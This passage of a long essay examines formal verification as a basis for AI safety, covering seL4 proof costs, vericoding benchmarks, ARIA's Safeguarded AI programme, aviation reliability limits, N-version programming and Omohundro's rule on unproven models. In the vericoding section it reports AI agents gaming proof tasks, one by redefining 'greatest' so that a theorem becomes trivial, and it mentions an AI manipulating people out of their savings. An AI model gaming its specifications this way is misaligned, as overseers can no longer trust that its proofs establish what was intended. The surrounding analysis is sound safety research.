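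HACMS shows that engineers can leave a large, unreliable program unproven if a proven kernel confines it. HACMS is weaker evidence that proven parts always make a safe system. Suppose one component correctly reports the aircraft's height in feet, and another provably keeps the aircraft above 100 metres, provided it receives the height in metres. Both proofs are valid, but if the first component reports 110 and the second treats that as metres, the aircraft is only 34 metres up.

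Engineers avoid this by stating what each part assumes and what it guarantees if those assumptions hold. They then prove that every assumption follows from the guarantees of the other parts. They must also rule out circular arguments, in which A is safe because B is, and B is safe because A is. One remedy is to let each part's guarantee at a given moment depend only on what the others guaranteed earlier. Some HACMS teams built design tools for this reasoning.

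The kernel's guarantees cover only part of what a pilot needs. seL4 can stop the camera software from writing to the flight software's memory, but if the design allows the camera software to send messages, the kernel will deliver false ones too. The flight software also needs enough processor time, which memory isolation does not provide. And if the pilot uses the camera to land, an attacker who controls the camera software can endanger the helicopter.

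### The ship that struck the Key Bridge

Dividing a system into compartments is much harder when its parts are generators, wires and people. In March 2024 the container ship Dali lost power and struck the Francis Scott Key Bridge in Baltimore. The bridge collapsed, killing six workers. A commenter in a discussion with Omohundro on LessWrong doubted that provable safety could have helped.

The commenter asked how anyone could prove that the ship would not lose power for long enough to hit something. A model based on basic physics would be impossibly complicated. A proof based on a circuit diagram would be trivial, because the diagram assumes that power sources never fail. The commenter saw no obviously correct level of detail in between. At most, engineers could prove that a modelled power supply was safe against a list of modelled threats, and the commenter was not convinced that this would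 be better than ordinary careful engineering.

Omohundro agreed that proof can't prevent physical failures. He wanted accurate bounds on their probability and designs that limit the damage. He asked why the backup power didn't let the crew stop the ship, why no anchor dropped automatically, and why tugboats didn't accompany a risky departure.

Federal investigators reported in November 2025 that a label on a signal wire had kept the wire from going fully into its terminal, and that the loose connection caused the first blackout. The finding supports the commenter, because a circuit diagram would have shown the wire as connected. But engineers can prepare for loose wires without modeling labels. They can assume that any one connection in the diagram may fail at any moment, for whatever reason, and require the ship to regain power within a set time. With 10,000 connections, that means 10,000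 cases. Allowing any two to fail together adds about 50 million more.

The investigators also found that the crew was using a fuel pump that did not restart automatically after a blackout, which led to a second loss of power. A model that included failures could have exposed this weakness, but only if it described how the crew actually ran the ship.

Another commenter thought that design was rarely the problem, because managers remove safety features, builders make mistakes and operators ignore manuals, and any of this can happen on any of some 60,000 ships. Omohundro replied that formal rules could also govern manufacturing, supply and maintenance. Secure records would make it harder to hide a skipped inspection and could prove that an inspector signed a form, but they could not ensure that the inspector noticed the loose wire.

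### How much a proof costs

Omohundro argued that formal proof need not take much more work than careful informal reasoning. He cited the de Bruijn factor, the length of a formal proof divided by the length of the same proof in ordinary mathematical writing, which he put at 4 to 10. The factor is named after Nicolaas de Bruijn, a Dutch mathematician who built one of the earliest systems for checking proofs by computer.

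Klein and colleagues reported spending 2.2 person-years on designing and programming the kernel, including its prototype, and about 20 on the proof. About 9 of those 20 went into reusable tools and libraries. They estimated that a similar proof for a new kernel would take 6 person-years.

| Comparison for seL4 | Ratio |
|---|---|
| Lines of proof to lines of C code | 23 |
| All proof work to design and programming | 9 |
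| Proof work specific to seL4 to design and programming | 5 |
| Estimated proof work for a similar new kernel to design and programming | 2.7 |

The proof is far longer than readers might expect from Omohundro's factor. According to Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, its 200,000 lines would make a stack of paper about half a metre high. The effort is within his range or below it. However, these ratios compare proving with programming, while the de Bruijn factor compares a formal proof with an informal one. Most programmers never write an informal proof that their code is correct, so they would have to do that reasoning as well.

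Klein and colleagues estimate that a new proven kernel would take 8 person-years in total, compared with a standard estimate of 4 for a kernel of seL4's size without any assurance. They also cite an industry rule of thumb that a demanding security certification costs $10,000 per line, or $87 million for seL4, and would give less assurance than the proof. For a small kernel that many other systems depend on, doubling the effort seems well worth it. However, the 8 person-years is a forecast by people who had just done the work, and a less experienced team would probably need longer.

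At 8 person-years for 8,700 lines, verifying 40 million lines would take about 37,000 person-years if the effort grew in proportion to size. It would probably grow faster, because engineers may have four times as many combinations to consider if a kernel has twice as many functions and twice as many invariants. The best way to save money is therefore to keep the trusted part small, as the HACMS engineers did.

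### Vericoding

Omohundro expected AI to reduce the cost by writing programs together with their proofs, as in proof-carrying code. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, including Tegmark, call this vericoding in *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025). A person writes a formal specification, and a language model writes the code and proves that it meets the specification. The name contrasts with "vibe coding", in which a person describes a program in everyday language and a model writes code that may contain bugs.

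One of their tasks is to add two binary numbers, each given as a list of zeros and ones. The specification requires the output to be another such list, with a value equal to the sum of the two inputs. The model may use any method it can prove correct.

The team collected 12,504 specifications from existing benchmarks, programming exercises and the documentation of mathematical libraries. Language models translated many of them between three systems: Dafny, a language designed for verification; Verus, which verifies Rust programs; and Lean, the proof assistant that the Keel team used. An SMT solver fills in many of the proof steps in Dafny and Verus, while the model has to direct more of the proof in Lean.

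The team tested nine models. Each model had five attempts at a task, or ten for a difficult set on large-number arithmetic. After a failed attempt, it received the checker's error messages.

| Language | Best single model | At least one of nine models | At least one model, large-number arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 67.5% | 82.2% | 48.4% |
| Rust with Verus | 30.9% | 44.3% | 4.8% |
| Lean | 17.9% | 26.8% | 12.9% |

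Pooling the results makes them look better, but it is legitimate when a checker can identify a correct answer. A user could run all nine models and keep any program that passes, which only takes more computing. The small size of the tasks is a more serious limitation, since most need fewer than 100 lines of code.

Results also varied with the type of task. On DafnyBench, an older test in which the model only has to verify existing programs, the best score by a single model rose from 68% in June 2024 to 89% in the 2025 tests. Newer models still did poorly on harder algorithms at the start of 2026. *AlgoVeri* (2026) reports that GPT-5.3 Codex solved 43% of the benchmark's classical algorithm problems in Dafny and only 12% in each of Verus and Lean.

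### Proofs for less than a dollar

By October 2026, some proofs in Lean had become cheap to produce. *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (Lwin, 2026) tested a framework that gives AI agents search tools and has a separate AI reviewer examine each proof. The test used 100 tasks from real projects, including compilers and type systems. Each task provided the code and the statement to be proved, and the agent had to write the proof.

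Several combinations of models and tools completed all 100 tasks. The cheapest, with the model GPT-5.6 Sol, cost $62 in total. Only 88 of its proofs met a stricter rule about what a proof may assume. Some of the projects contained unproved lemmas, so proofs that used them were also incomplete. Lwin did not test the full set of 500 tasks, so the perfect score may not hold for all of them.

Agents can also work on longer proofs with strategic guidance from a person. In Lwin's framework, GPT-6 Astra completed a development of about 28,600 lines this way. That is roughly a seventh the length of the seL4 proof, but the comparison is crude because the proofs use different systems and concern different subjects.

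Building a whole program is harder than filling in a missing proof. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) asked agents to write both the code and the proofs for 43 software projects with 2,705 specifications in total. The best agent, GPT-5.5 at its highest effort setting, completed 27 projects within 90 minutes each. It proved 87% of the specifications, but a single unproved one can hide a serious bug. Every agent failed on 10 of the projects, even when given working code. Lwin's tests used newer models, so these scores may already understate what agents can do.

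Ye and colleagues found that the missing proofs often depended on a few shared invariants that the agent had failed to discover. Finding invariants also took most of the effort in the first stage of the seL4 proof. The cheap proofs in Lwin's test came from projects where people had already chosen the definitions and much of the structure. The evidence that AI reduces costs is therefore much clearer for proving a well-prepared statement than for verifying a new kernel.

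Proofs can be easier when the agent also writes the code. In five cases that Ye and colleagues examined, an agent replaced a complicated algorithm with a simpler, slower one and then proved every specification. With the original algorithms, the same agents had proved only 201 of the 250. A slower algorithm is a sensible choice for a program that runs once a night. But the warehouse cart has to check its route within 10 milliseconds, so if the specification doesn't mention speed, the agent could produce a checker that is correct but too slow to use.

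### A correct proof of the wrong thing

One example in *Vero* is a small bank ledger. One specification requires a new account to have a balance of zero. A program that emptied every other account whenever someone opened a new one could still be proven to meet this requirement, so a further specification has to require that all other balances stay the same. Ye and colleagues tried to prevent such gaps by placing several overlapping requirements on each function.

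Gaps of this kind are common in the benchmarks. Bursuc and colleagues manually inspected a sample of solutions that the checker had accepted, and judged that about 9% of the specifications were too weak and another 15% were poor translations of the originals. If these rates held for a real product, nearly a quarter of its proofs would establish something other than what its designers intended.

A specification can also contain requirements that contradict each other. No program can meet them all, so an agent could search forever. Ye and colleagues therefore let agents submit a proof that a specification is impossible to meet, which exposed several errors that human reviewers had missed. But the method can't detect a missing requirement, because the remaining requirements may still be consistent.

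An agent may exploit the definitions as well. In Lwin's example, a theorem states that a number is the greatest member of a set. If the agent redefines "greatest" to mean only "a member", the theorem looks the same but is much easier to prove. Lwin's framework rejects such redefinitions automatically. Klein and colleagues acknowledge that a kernel proof can also reproduce mistakes in its specification. They argue that people can find mistakes more easily in the abstract specification than in the C code, because the specification is about a third as long and uses simpler concepts.

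The Beneficial AI Foundation, where many of the vericoding researchers work, has set out to verify curve25519-dalek, a Rust library that does some of the arithmetic behind encryption in the messaging app Signal. The arithmetic uses remainders after division by the prime 2^255 − 19. These numbers are too large for a processor to handle in one piece, so the library splits each into five 51-bit parts and stores each part in a 64-bit space.

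This suits formal verification well. For addition, the specification requires the five output parts to represent the sum of the two inputs, up to a multiple of the prime. The proof also has to show that no part overflows its space. With 13 spare bits, the program can add as many as 8,192 numbers before it has to carry digits from one part to the next. A program that carried too late would give wrong answers only for rare inputs, which random tests could easily miss.

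Even a complete proof of the library would cover only one layer of Signal. The messaging protocol, the random number generator and the phone's operating system would each need their own proofs, and users can still make mistakes. In March 2025, senior US officials accidentally added a journalist to a Signal group discussing military strikes. The app worked correctly and delivered the messages to every member of the group.

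### ARIA's change of plan

The British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) started the Safeguarded AI programme in 2024 to bring AI and formal proof together. It was led by David Dalrymple, who helped write the Guaranteed Safe AI framework. The original plan was for powerful AI to act only through a gatekeeper. For example, an AI might design a controller for an electricity grid and prove that, in a formal model of the grid, the risk of harm stayed below an agreed limit. The gatekeeper would let the controller run only if the proof passed.

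ARIA hoped that successful examples in industry would build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only in this way. This was close to Omohundro's rule, except that the gatekeeper would check an AI's proposed actions, so nobody would have to prove the AI itself safe.

In November 2025, ARIA cancelled the part of the programme that would have developed specialised AI for this work, shortly before the deadline for applications. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He thought that general models would soon acquire many of the necessary skills without ARIA's help, and that he would probably have rejected all the applicants anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million to open-source tools for modelling and proof.

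By May 2026 the programme had a new director, Nora Ammann, and a second thesis, that it should concentrate on making society harder to attack. In *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann adds a political reason for the change, which is that international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely to come in time. The pace of AI progress had made proofs easier to find but left less time to persuade governments to require them.

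The new aim is closer to what Omohundro defended in the LessWrong debate. He complained that critics kept discussing very hard problems, such as finding bad thoughts in a neural network, when he mainly wanted proof for mundane software and hardware. Ammann also expects people's work to change as AI agents produce more of the proofs. Errors in what the proofs rely on will then matter more, so the programme funds tools that help people write and examine specifications and assumptions.

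ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a call for proposals published on 20 May, offered £20 million for cybersecurity. ARIA wanted three to six teams, each with about £2.5 million to £3.5 million, to build important software with machine-checked proofs, and one independent team to attack it. ARIA planned to notify the first applicants by the end of July and for the projects to run from 1 September to November 2027.

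One suggested project is a program that manages access to a private network. Its developers would have to prove that only authorised devices can find and reach one another, and that this remains true when someone replaces a key or cancels a stolen laptop's access. The proof would assume that the encrypted connections are secure and that users' identities are genuine. If an office issued an identity to an impostor, the program could let the impostor in and still meet its specification.

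ARIA argues that if a program provably stays within its specified behaviour, "there is nothing left for the attacker to find". It restricts this claim to attacks that send data to a computer, which excludes deceiving staff, tampering with suppliers and measuring a device's physical emissions. It estimates that the attacks it covers account for 30% to 40% of the worldwide cost of attacks. Rowhammer doesn't fit neatly into either group. ARIA wants to extend proofs down to the hardware, but it notes that many processors are described only in hundreds of pages of ambiguous prose.

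The teams will work in eight-week cycles, with six weeks for building and proving, one for attacks and one for review. The attackers can watch the work from the beginning, which gives them time to prepare. But they have only one week to attack up to five systems, compared with six weeks for the helicopter, so a system that survives one cycle will not have been tested very hard. Repeated cycles should help. ARIA also requires the teams to publish all their specifications and proofs, so that outsiders can look for missing requirements before an attacker finds them.

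## Aviation's one-in-a-billion rule and the limits of testing

ARIA's teams have to prove their software correct, but airliners carry millions of people a day on software that nobody has proved correct. Aviation regulators approve it on other evidence. They require any failure that could destroy an airliner to be "extremely improbable", which they interpret as less than once in a billion flight hours (a rate below 10⁻⁹ per hour). They also forbid designs in which a single failure could cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is, so every critical function needs some kind of backup.

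The number comes from accident statistics. Older airliners had roughly one serious accident per million flight hours, and failures of the aircraft's own systems caused about a tenth of these. Regulators wanted new aircraft to do no worse, which allowed a rate of 10⁻⁷ per flight hour for all system failures together. They assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failures, which left 10⁻⁹ for each.

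The target is less extreme than it sounds. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, considered a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that flies for 30 years, or about 100 million hours in total. If a critical system fails at a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour, there is still about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in the fleet over that time, and each aircraft has many critical systems. Some targets are stricter, such as 10⁻¹² per hour for a processor on urban trains.

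### How long a test would take

Suppose a system fails at random at a constant rate of λ per hour. Its chance of running for t hours without a failure is e^(−λt). Engineers who want 99% confidence that the rate is below 10⁻⁹ need a test so long that a system with exactly that rate would pass it only 1% of the time:

e^(−t/10⁹) = 0.01, so t = 10⁹ × ln 100 ≈ 4.6 × 10⁹ hours.

That is about 525,000 years without a single failure. If one failure occurs, the total rises to about 6.6 billion hours.

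| Rate to demonstrate | Test time with one copy | Test time with 100 copies |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ per hour | 5 years | 19 days |
| 10⁻⁵ per hour | 53 years | 6 months |
| 10⁻⁷ per hour | 5,300 years | 53 years |
| 10⁻⁹ per hour | 525,000 years | 5,250 years |

Fixing bugs during the test helps less than one might hope. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), took data on a program whose failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 as programmers removed its first six bugs. They assumed the program would keep improving at the same pace. To reach the aviation target in a system that handles ten inputs a second, the programmers would then have to remove 23 bugs, and the last one would take about 340,000 years to appear. Each repair can also introduce a new bug.

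Cheap computers have made it possible to simulate far more hours than in 1993. Littlewood and Strigini welcomed this in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), a review of their own argument 20 years later, but noted that other doubts then become more important. The simulator may leave out something that matters, or the program that judges the answers may be wrong, and simulating more hours reduces neither risk.

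All these figures hold only if the test inputs resemble those in normal use. An attacker's inputs do not, so even 525,000 years without a failure would give no upper bound on how often a hostile AI could make the system fail.

### The conclusions of 1993 and the replies

Butler and Finelli concluded that experiments cannot show that software meets such a target. They saw two alternatives, accepting much weaker targets or giving up on experimental measurement, and found neither appealing. Experiments also can't settle whether formal verification or duplicated software is better at this level, because the comparison would take as long as testing whether software meets the target.

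Littlewood and Strigini reached the same impasse with Bayesian statistics, in which an observer starts with a prior belief and updates it on the evidence. If the observer has no initial opinion about the failure rate and sees t₀ hours without a failure, the probability of surviving another t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

After 1,000 hours without failure, a system still has a 1% chance of failing in the next ten. To have an even chance of lasting another billion hours, it must already have run for a billion without failing.

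Engineers have some grounds for confidence before testing begins, because they know the design and how similar products have performed. But nearly all their confidence has to come from this knowledge rather than from the test. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of someone who can test for only 1,000 hours and wants an even chance that the system will last a million hours. That person has to believe almost the whole claim before the test begins.

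A good development process gives only weak support for such a belief. If a company's last 20 products all met their targets, then with no other information, the estimated chance that the next one won't is 1/22, or about 4.5%. Even this estimate is optimistic, because it assumes that the new product resembles the old ones and that the old ones are known to have met their targets, which nobody can confirm by measurement.

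A careful process can also produce an unsafe system. On the Boeing 737 MAX, a program called MCAS could push the nose down based on a single sensor's reading. Faulty readings triggered it on two flights, in 2018 and 2019, and the crashes killed 346 people. The program did what its requirements stated, so proving that its code met them wouldn't have prevented the crashes.

Operating experience is the best of these kinds of evidence because it comes from the real system in use, but it comes late. In 30 years, the fleet of 1,000 aircraft would fly only about 2% of the hours that the 99% test requires, and any change to the software weakens the evidence gathered before it. A system can also fail after a long record of success. Bell's telephone exchanges in the US reportedly met their limit of three minutes of downtime per year until a large outage in January 1990.

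Some engineers used these results to defend the existing practice of certifying software without any failure rate, since nobody could measure one. Littlewood and Strigini disagreed, writing in 2011 that a system of this kind can be deployed only with limited confidence, or not at all. Regulators could also set a weaker requirement for its first years, but that would be an open political decision about acceptable risk. This approach allows a choice that Omohundro's rule excludes, although it still requires regulators to admit what they don't know.

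A designer can also build a system so that no single program needs such a low failure rate. Guidelines for the British nuclear industry did this by not allowing claims that safety software has less than a 10⁻⁴ chance of failing each time the plant needs it. Engineers can test for that probability, since about 46,000 simulated emergencies without a failure are enough to show it with 99% confidence. The protection system of the Sizewell B reactor needed a failure probability of 10⁻⁷, so under this limit a second safety mechanism would have to work in at least 999 of every 1,000 emergencies in which the software fails.

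### Why two channels do not multiply

If the second mechanism is tested separately and fails once in 1,000 emergencies, multiplying 10⁻⁴ by 10⁻³ gives the probability that both mechanisms fail only if their failures are independent. That assumption is often reasonable for parts that wear out in separate boxes, but software fails because people made mistakes, and different people tend to make the same ones.

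Knight and Leveson tested the assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They gave students at two American universities the same specification for a small anti-missile program that had to decide from simulated radar echoes whether to launch an interceptor. The students were not to discuss the project with one another, and each program had to pass 200 tests to be accepted.

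This produced 27 programs, which Knight and Leveson ran on a million random inputs. Six never failed, and each of the others gave correct answers more than 99% of the time. If the programs had failed independently at the observed rates, two or more should have failed together on about 127 inputs. They did so on 1,255, almost ten times as many, and on two of those inputs eight programs failed at once.

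Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not after a computer has rounded the numbers. More than one programmer checked whether three points lie on a line by testing for an angle of zero, and forgot that the angle can also be 180 degrees. The most experienced real-time programmer made several mistakes that others had also made.

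Advocates of multiple versions criticised the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of them of misstating what it had done. The programs had at most about 1,000 lines and nearly all the programmers had little professional experience, so the factor of ten may not carry over to an aircraft. But the experiment shows that engineers cannot simply assume that versions fail independently. Knight and Leveson claimed only that extra versions may help less than the multiplication suggests, not that they are useless.

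Programs can fail together even if their authors have nothing in common, because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, and each program fails on a tenth of the hard inputs and on no others. Each program then fails on one input in 1,000. Multiplication predicts that both fail on one in a million, but on a hard input both fail with probability 1/100, so the true figure is one in 10,000. If θ is the chance that a randomly chosen program fails on a given input, then

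P(both fail) = (average of θ)² + (variance of θ).

Multiplication leaves out the variance, which is zero only if every input is equally hard.

A system of three programs that vote has the same problem. Butler and Finelli consider three versions that each fail once in a million executions and run once a second. If failures are independent, the probability that two versions fail together in a given hour is about 10⁻⁸. Without that assumption, they could say only that the probability lies between zero and about 10⁻². Testing can't easily narrow this range, because joint failures are too rare to observe.

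Writing extra versions of a program used to cost too much for most projects, but language models have made it cheap. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people have started to generate many programs from one specification. Versions from a single model probably share more mistakes than versions written by 27 students, since they all come from the same training.

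### What this means for a fallback

A fallback runs only when something has already gone wrong with the main controller, so its failure rate in those cases is the one that matters. Suppose the warehouse cart's planner fails once in 10,000 trips, and a fallback built by the same team fails in one test in 1,000. If the team misunderstood how the cart behaves on a wet floor, both may fail on the same trips. If the fallback fails on a tenth of the trips where the planner fails, the cart has an accident once in 100,000 trips, instead of the once in ten million expected from the test results.

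Hiring a second team helps, but the Knight and Leveson result suggests that it helps less than people expect. Giving the fallback a different and much easier job probably helps more. A program that only applies the brakes doesn't need the geometry that confused the students. Designers can also use the second program only to detect disagreement. On Swedish railways around Gothenburg, two programs controlled the signals, and if their results differed, the lights turned red. This doesn't catch errors that both programs make in the same way.

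A proven fallback allows a better calculation, which Littlewood and the computer scientist John Rushby worked out. Let p be the probability that the main controller fails on a given trip, and q the probability that the fallback contains any fault at all. Assume the worst, that a faulty fallback fails every time the main controller does. The cart then has an accident only if the fallback is faulty and the main controller fails, so

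P(accident) ≤ p × q.

The two probabilities can be multiplied here because the fallback was either perfect or not when its programmers finished it, and the difficulty of the trip doesn't change that. With p = 1/10,000 and q = 1/1,000, the bound is one in ten million.

The calculation only works for a fallback simple enough to be perfect, and somebody has to estimate q. A proof is the obvious basis for that estimate, but Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that nobody collected figures on how often "proved" properties turned out to be false. A shared error may also make both probability estimates too low. For example, if both programs rely on the same wrong braking distance, the proof will not reveal the mistake.

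### Parnas and the software for missile defence

In 1983 President Reagan asked American scientists to make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete". The resulting programme, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), needed software that could detect an attack, tell warheads from decoys and direct weapons at the warheads. David Parnas, a computer scientist who had worked on software for military aircraft for more than eight years, joined a panel that advised the programme. He resigned in June 1985 and explained why in eight short essays, published as *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (Parnas, 1985), which argued that nobody could ever have good reason to trust this software.

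He did not object to defence research in general. His main point was that nobody could test the system under realistic conditions before the war in which it had to work. Military software became reliable because people used and repaired it. Programmers flew out to ships by helicopter, and the trucks that carried computers in Vietnam had debugging notes on their walls. A nuclear war would be over before programmers could make such repairs.

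Parnas also considered whether a fallback could make up for undetected errors. He had seen software fail gracefully only where engineers could predict the likely failures, the failures were rare and independent, the system had spare capacity, and a missed deadline did no lasting harm. Missile defence met none of these conditions. The enemy would choose what to destroy, and many computers could fail at once.

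He thought proof would not help either. The proofs he had seen covered programs of well under 500 lines and barely addressed hardware failure. More importantly, nobody had a specification. The designers didn't know what the enemy's warheads and decoys would look like, and the enemy could change them on the day of an attack. He wrote that even if he were given a proof of the software, he would not know what it meant.

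The Eastport Study Group gave the official answer in *A Report to the Director, Strategic Defense Initiative Organization* (1986). The panel concluded that the computers and battle-management software were feasible with technology that could be developed in the following years. It wanted a loosely coordinated system of largely independent parts, which engineers could test more easily than a single centralised program. Cohen and Seitz later defended the report in *Star Wars Software* and complained that Parnas was responding to his own concerns instead of the report's contents.

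Others objected to the word "never". *Computing for SDI* (JMC, 1985), a Stanford note under the initials of the AI pioneer John McCarthy, argued that no law of computer science rules out verifying even the most complex programs. This is a fair reply to the claim about size, and the seL4 proof has since covered a program many times longer than any whose proof Parnas had seen. But the reply doesn't address the missing specification. Dividing the system into independent parts has a similar limit, because engineers can test each part against the decoys they have thought of but not against those the enemy has kept secret.

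In 1988 Congress's Office of Technology Assessment sided largely with Parnas and found a significant probability that a software fault would make the defence fail catastrophically. The Heritage Foundation rejected this finding in *Meeting the Challenge of SDI Battle Management* and wanted the programme to continue. The US never built the system, so its performance could not settle the dispute.

Parnas's argument resembles Omohundro's rule, but he had much less faith in proof. He argued against relying on the system at all because neither testing nor proof was possible. That conclusion is easier to accept for missile defence than for aircraft. A government that wrongly trusts its missile defence may take risks it would otherwise avoid, whereas an airline can introduce a new aircraft gradually and ground it when something goes wrong.

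### What the rules require now

None of the main standards and laws on critical software or AI makes a mathematical proof a general condition of approval.

| Rule | What it covers | Role of proof | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| DO-178C | Software in aircraft | Not required | Reviews and tests |
| DO-333 | Formal methods in aircraft software | Can replace some reviews and tests | Sound formal analysis |
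| IEC 61508 | Industrial safety systems | Highly recommended at the top level | Approved techniques and tests |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | AI in safety functions | One option | Guidance only |
| European aviation proposals | Machine learning in aviation | One option | Data checks, tests and monitoring |
| Article 15, EU AI Act | High-risk AI | Not required | Accuracy, robustness and security measures |

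DO-178C, the standard that regulators accept for aircraft software, assigns software to a level according to the harm a failure could cause, and sets 71 objectives for the highest level. For example, developers have to trace every piece of code to a requirement and show that each condition in a decision can change the result. If the cart should brake when it is moving and detects a person, or when a fault light is on, four well-chosen tests are enough to show this for all three conditions. But those tests won't reveal whether the designers forgot a fourth condition.

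The one-in-a-billion target does not apply to software. According to an early version of the standard, no available method could estimate the probability of software errors with enough confidence, and *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes very similar wording from a later version. Regulators therefore set a numerical target for the aircraft's systems and accept evidence of careful work for their software. The Airbus A320 entered service on this basis in 1988. In *Design for Validation*, Johnson and Butler report that a British regulator admitted nobody could fully verify the A320's software. ACAS X also later entered service without a complete proof.

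DO-333, the formal-methods supplement from 2011, lets developers replace some reviews and tests with proofs if the method is sound. They still have to run tests on the real hardware, because a proof about code may rest on wrong assumptions about the processor. Airbus had already replaced some tests of small program units with proofs for the A380.

IEC 61508 covers most other industries. Ladkin (2011) explains in *Functional Safety of Software-Based Critical Systems* that engineers who use it estimate a risk and reduce it until it is acceptable. The standard has four safety integrity levels (SILs). At SIL 4, a system in continuous use may have at most one dangerous failure in 100 million hours. For software at this level, the standard highly recommends formal methods and statistical testing, although it states that such testing can hardly demonstrate very high reliability. Littlewood and Strigini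 found it astonishing that experts still could not agree on what failure rate a developer may claim after following all the recommendations.

The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 does not ban AI at higher safety levels, although people often cite it as a ban. It marks one use, AI that corrects faults, as "not recommended" from SIL 2 upwards, and a developer who uses it anyway has to justify the choice to the assessor. The edition has no detailed rules for neural networks.

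A companion document from 2024, ISO/IEC TR 5469, is intended to fill this gap. It sorts AI technology into three classes: AI that existing safety standards can handle, AI that needs additional methods, and AI for which no known methods are sufficient. It also describes designs in which a conventional program supervises the AI, much like the monitor in Simplex. As a technical report, it contains advice but no requirements, which its successor, TS 22440, is meant to add. ISO/PAS 8800 provides separate guidance on AI in cars.

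The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) proposed its first detailed rules for trustworthy AI in November 2025, building on its earlier guidance for machine learning. A developer has to define the conditions in which a network will operate, show that the training data cover them, and monitor whether the aircraft has left them. The guidance lists formal methods among the ways to show that a network behaves stably. EASA also asks for bounds on how well the network will perform on new data, but the amount of test data limits these bounds, as it does in any other testing. If a network makes no errors on a million independent test images, developers can conclude with 99% confidence only that its error rate is below about 4.6 per million. At that rate, a network that examines ten images a second could still make an error every six hours.

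Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Providers must state the system's accuracy in its instructions and protect it against attacks such as tampering with training data. They may achieve robustness through redundancy, including "backup or fail-safe plans", but the article does not require them to have such a plan or to prove that it would work. A provider could therefore comply with a fallback that nobody has verified.

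These duties were due to apply from August 2026. The National Law Review reported in July that an amending law had postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. Article 15 does not apply directly to aircraft or cars. Instead, the Act requires the European Commission to take the article's requirements into account when it writes new rules under the separate aviation and vehicle laws.

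## Large language models and the rule against unproven systems

Regulators don't require proofs for large language models either, and no developer has offered one for a publicly available model. A language model is a neural network that takes a text as input and assigns a probability to every token that could come next, where a token is a word or part of a word. A program picks one of these tokens, adds it to the text and runs the network again. Many models also work as agents, meaning other software carries out some of what they write, for example by sending an email or running a command.

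Taken literally, Omohundro's rule would remove all of these systems from the market. His other comments from August 2024 suggest a narrower rule.

### Three readings of the rule

| Reading | What someone has to prove | Effect on today's chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| No unproven models | The model itself never violates its specification | Developers would have to withdraw them |
| Checked actions | Each dangerous action is safe, whatever the model is like | They could keep talking, but dangerous machines would ignore unproven commands |
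| Bounded harm | The expected harm stays below an agreed limit | Release would depend on the limit and on a proof that nobody has |

When a commenter asked about large neural networks, Omohundro answered that trying to bound their behaviour may not be fruitful. He wanted the AI to write a program or control policy for the task, together with a proof that it meets the safety requirements. He said an AI that can't do this has "no business taking actions in a dangerous setting". By contrast, his sentence about exposing the public sounds like a ban on the unproven models themselves, and in their 2023 paper he and Tegmark advised anyone who wants to be sure of an AGI's behaviour never to run a version without a proof.

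That wording is close to his rule about the public, but it restricts a model's actions, not whether the model can run. He hoped to use powerful AIs in untrusted data centres in untrusted countries, because a small checker could confirm their proofs. That plan requires letting unproven models run, so he holds the checked-actions reading for language models. Where chance is unavoidable, he accepts bounds on probability, but only for events that an adversary can't influence.

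He also had a practical reason not to rely on a ban. He thought the safest world would be one without AI, and the next safest would be one with a long pause in its development. By 2024 he believed neither was still possible, because anyone could download capable models and one of them ran on a $90 computer.

The checked-actions reading has a large gap, because much of what a chatbot does is talk to people. If it persuades someone to give away their savings, the bank still receives a valid instruction from the account's owner. A commenter with experience in cryptography asked Omohundro whether people still have secure property if an AI talks them out of their goals with a convincing but false argument. Nobody could specify that kind of harm without first specifying the person's goals.

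Omohundro agreed that such questions matter but thought they could wait while society began by formalising simpler things, such as voting procedures. The commenter replied that this more modest plan covers neither manipulation nor AI-designed bioweapons, and so can't replace a pause in AI development. Omohundro said the plan was only a first stage. The commenter seems right about manipulation, since nobody in the exchange offered a specification for it.

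### Why bounds on the network fail

Interval arithmetic, which replaces each number with a range, gives too wide a result even for Omohundro's example of x − x. If u lies in [a, b] and v lies in [c, d], then u − v lies in [a − d, b − c], because the smallest difference pairs the smallest u with the largest v. With x in [0, 1], this gives [−1, 1] instead of 0, because the rule does not require both x's to have the same value.

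Splitting the range into ten equal pieces and treating each one separately narrows the result to [−0.1, 0.1]. But splitting each of 1,000 inputs into ten pieces would make 10^1000 cases.

The excess also grows from one layer of a network to the next. Suppose one layer turns the numbers u and v into their sum s and their difference d, and the next layer computes (s + d)/2 and (s − d)/2, which are u and v again. If u and v lie between −1 and 1, interval arithmetic puts s and d between −2 and 2, and then puts both results between −2 and 2. Every such pair of layers doubles the range. After 80 layers the calculated limit is about a trillion, although the true values are still between −1 and 1. Language models rescale their numbers between layers, which can stop this growth, but the calculated range is still useless if it allows every possible output.

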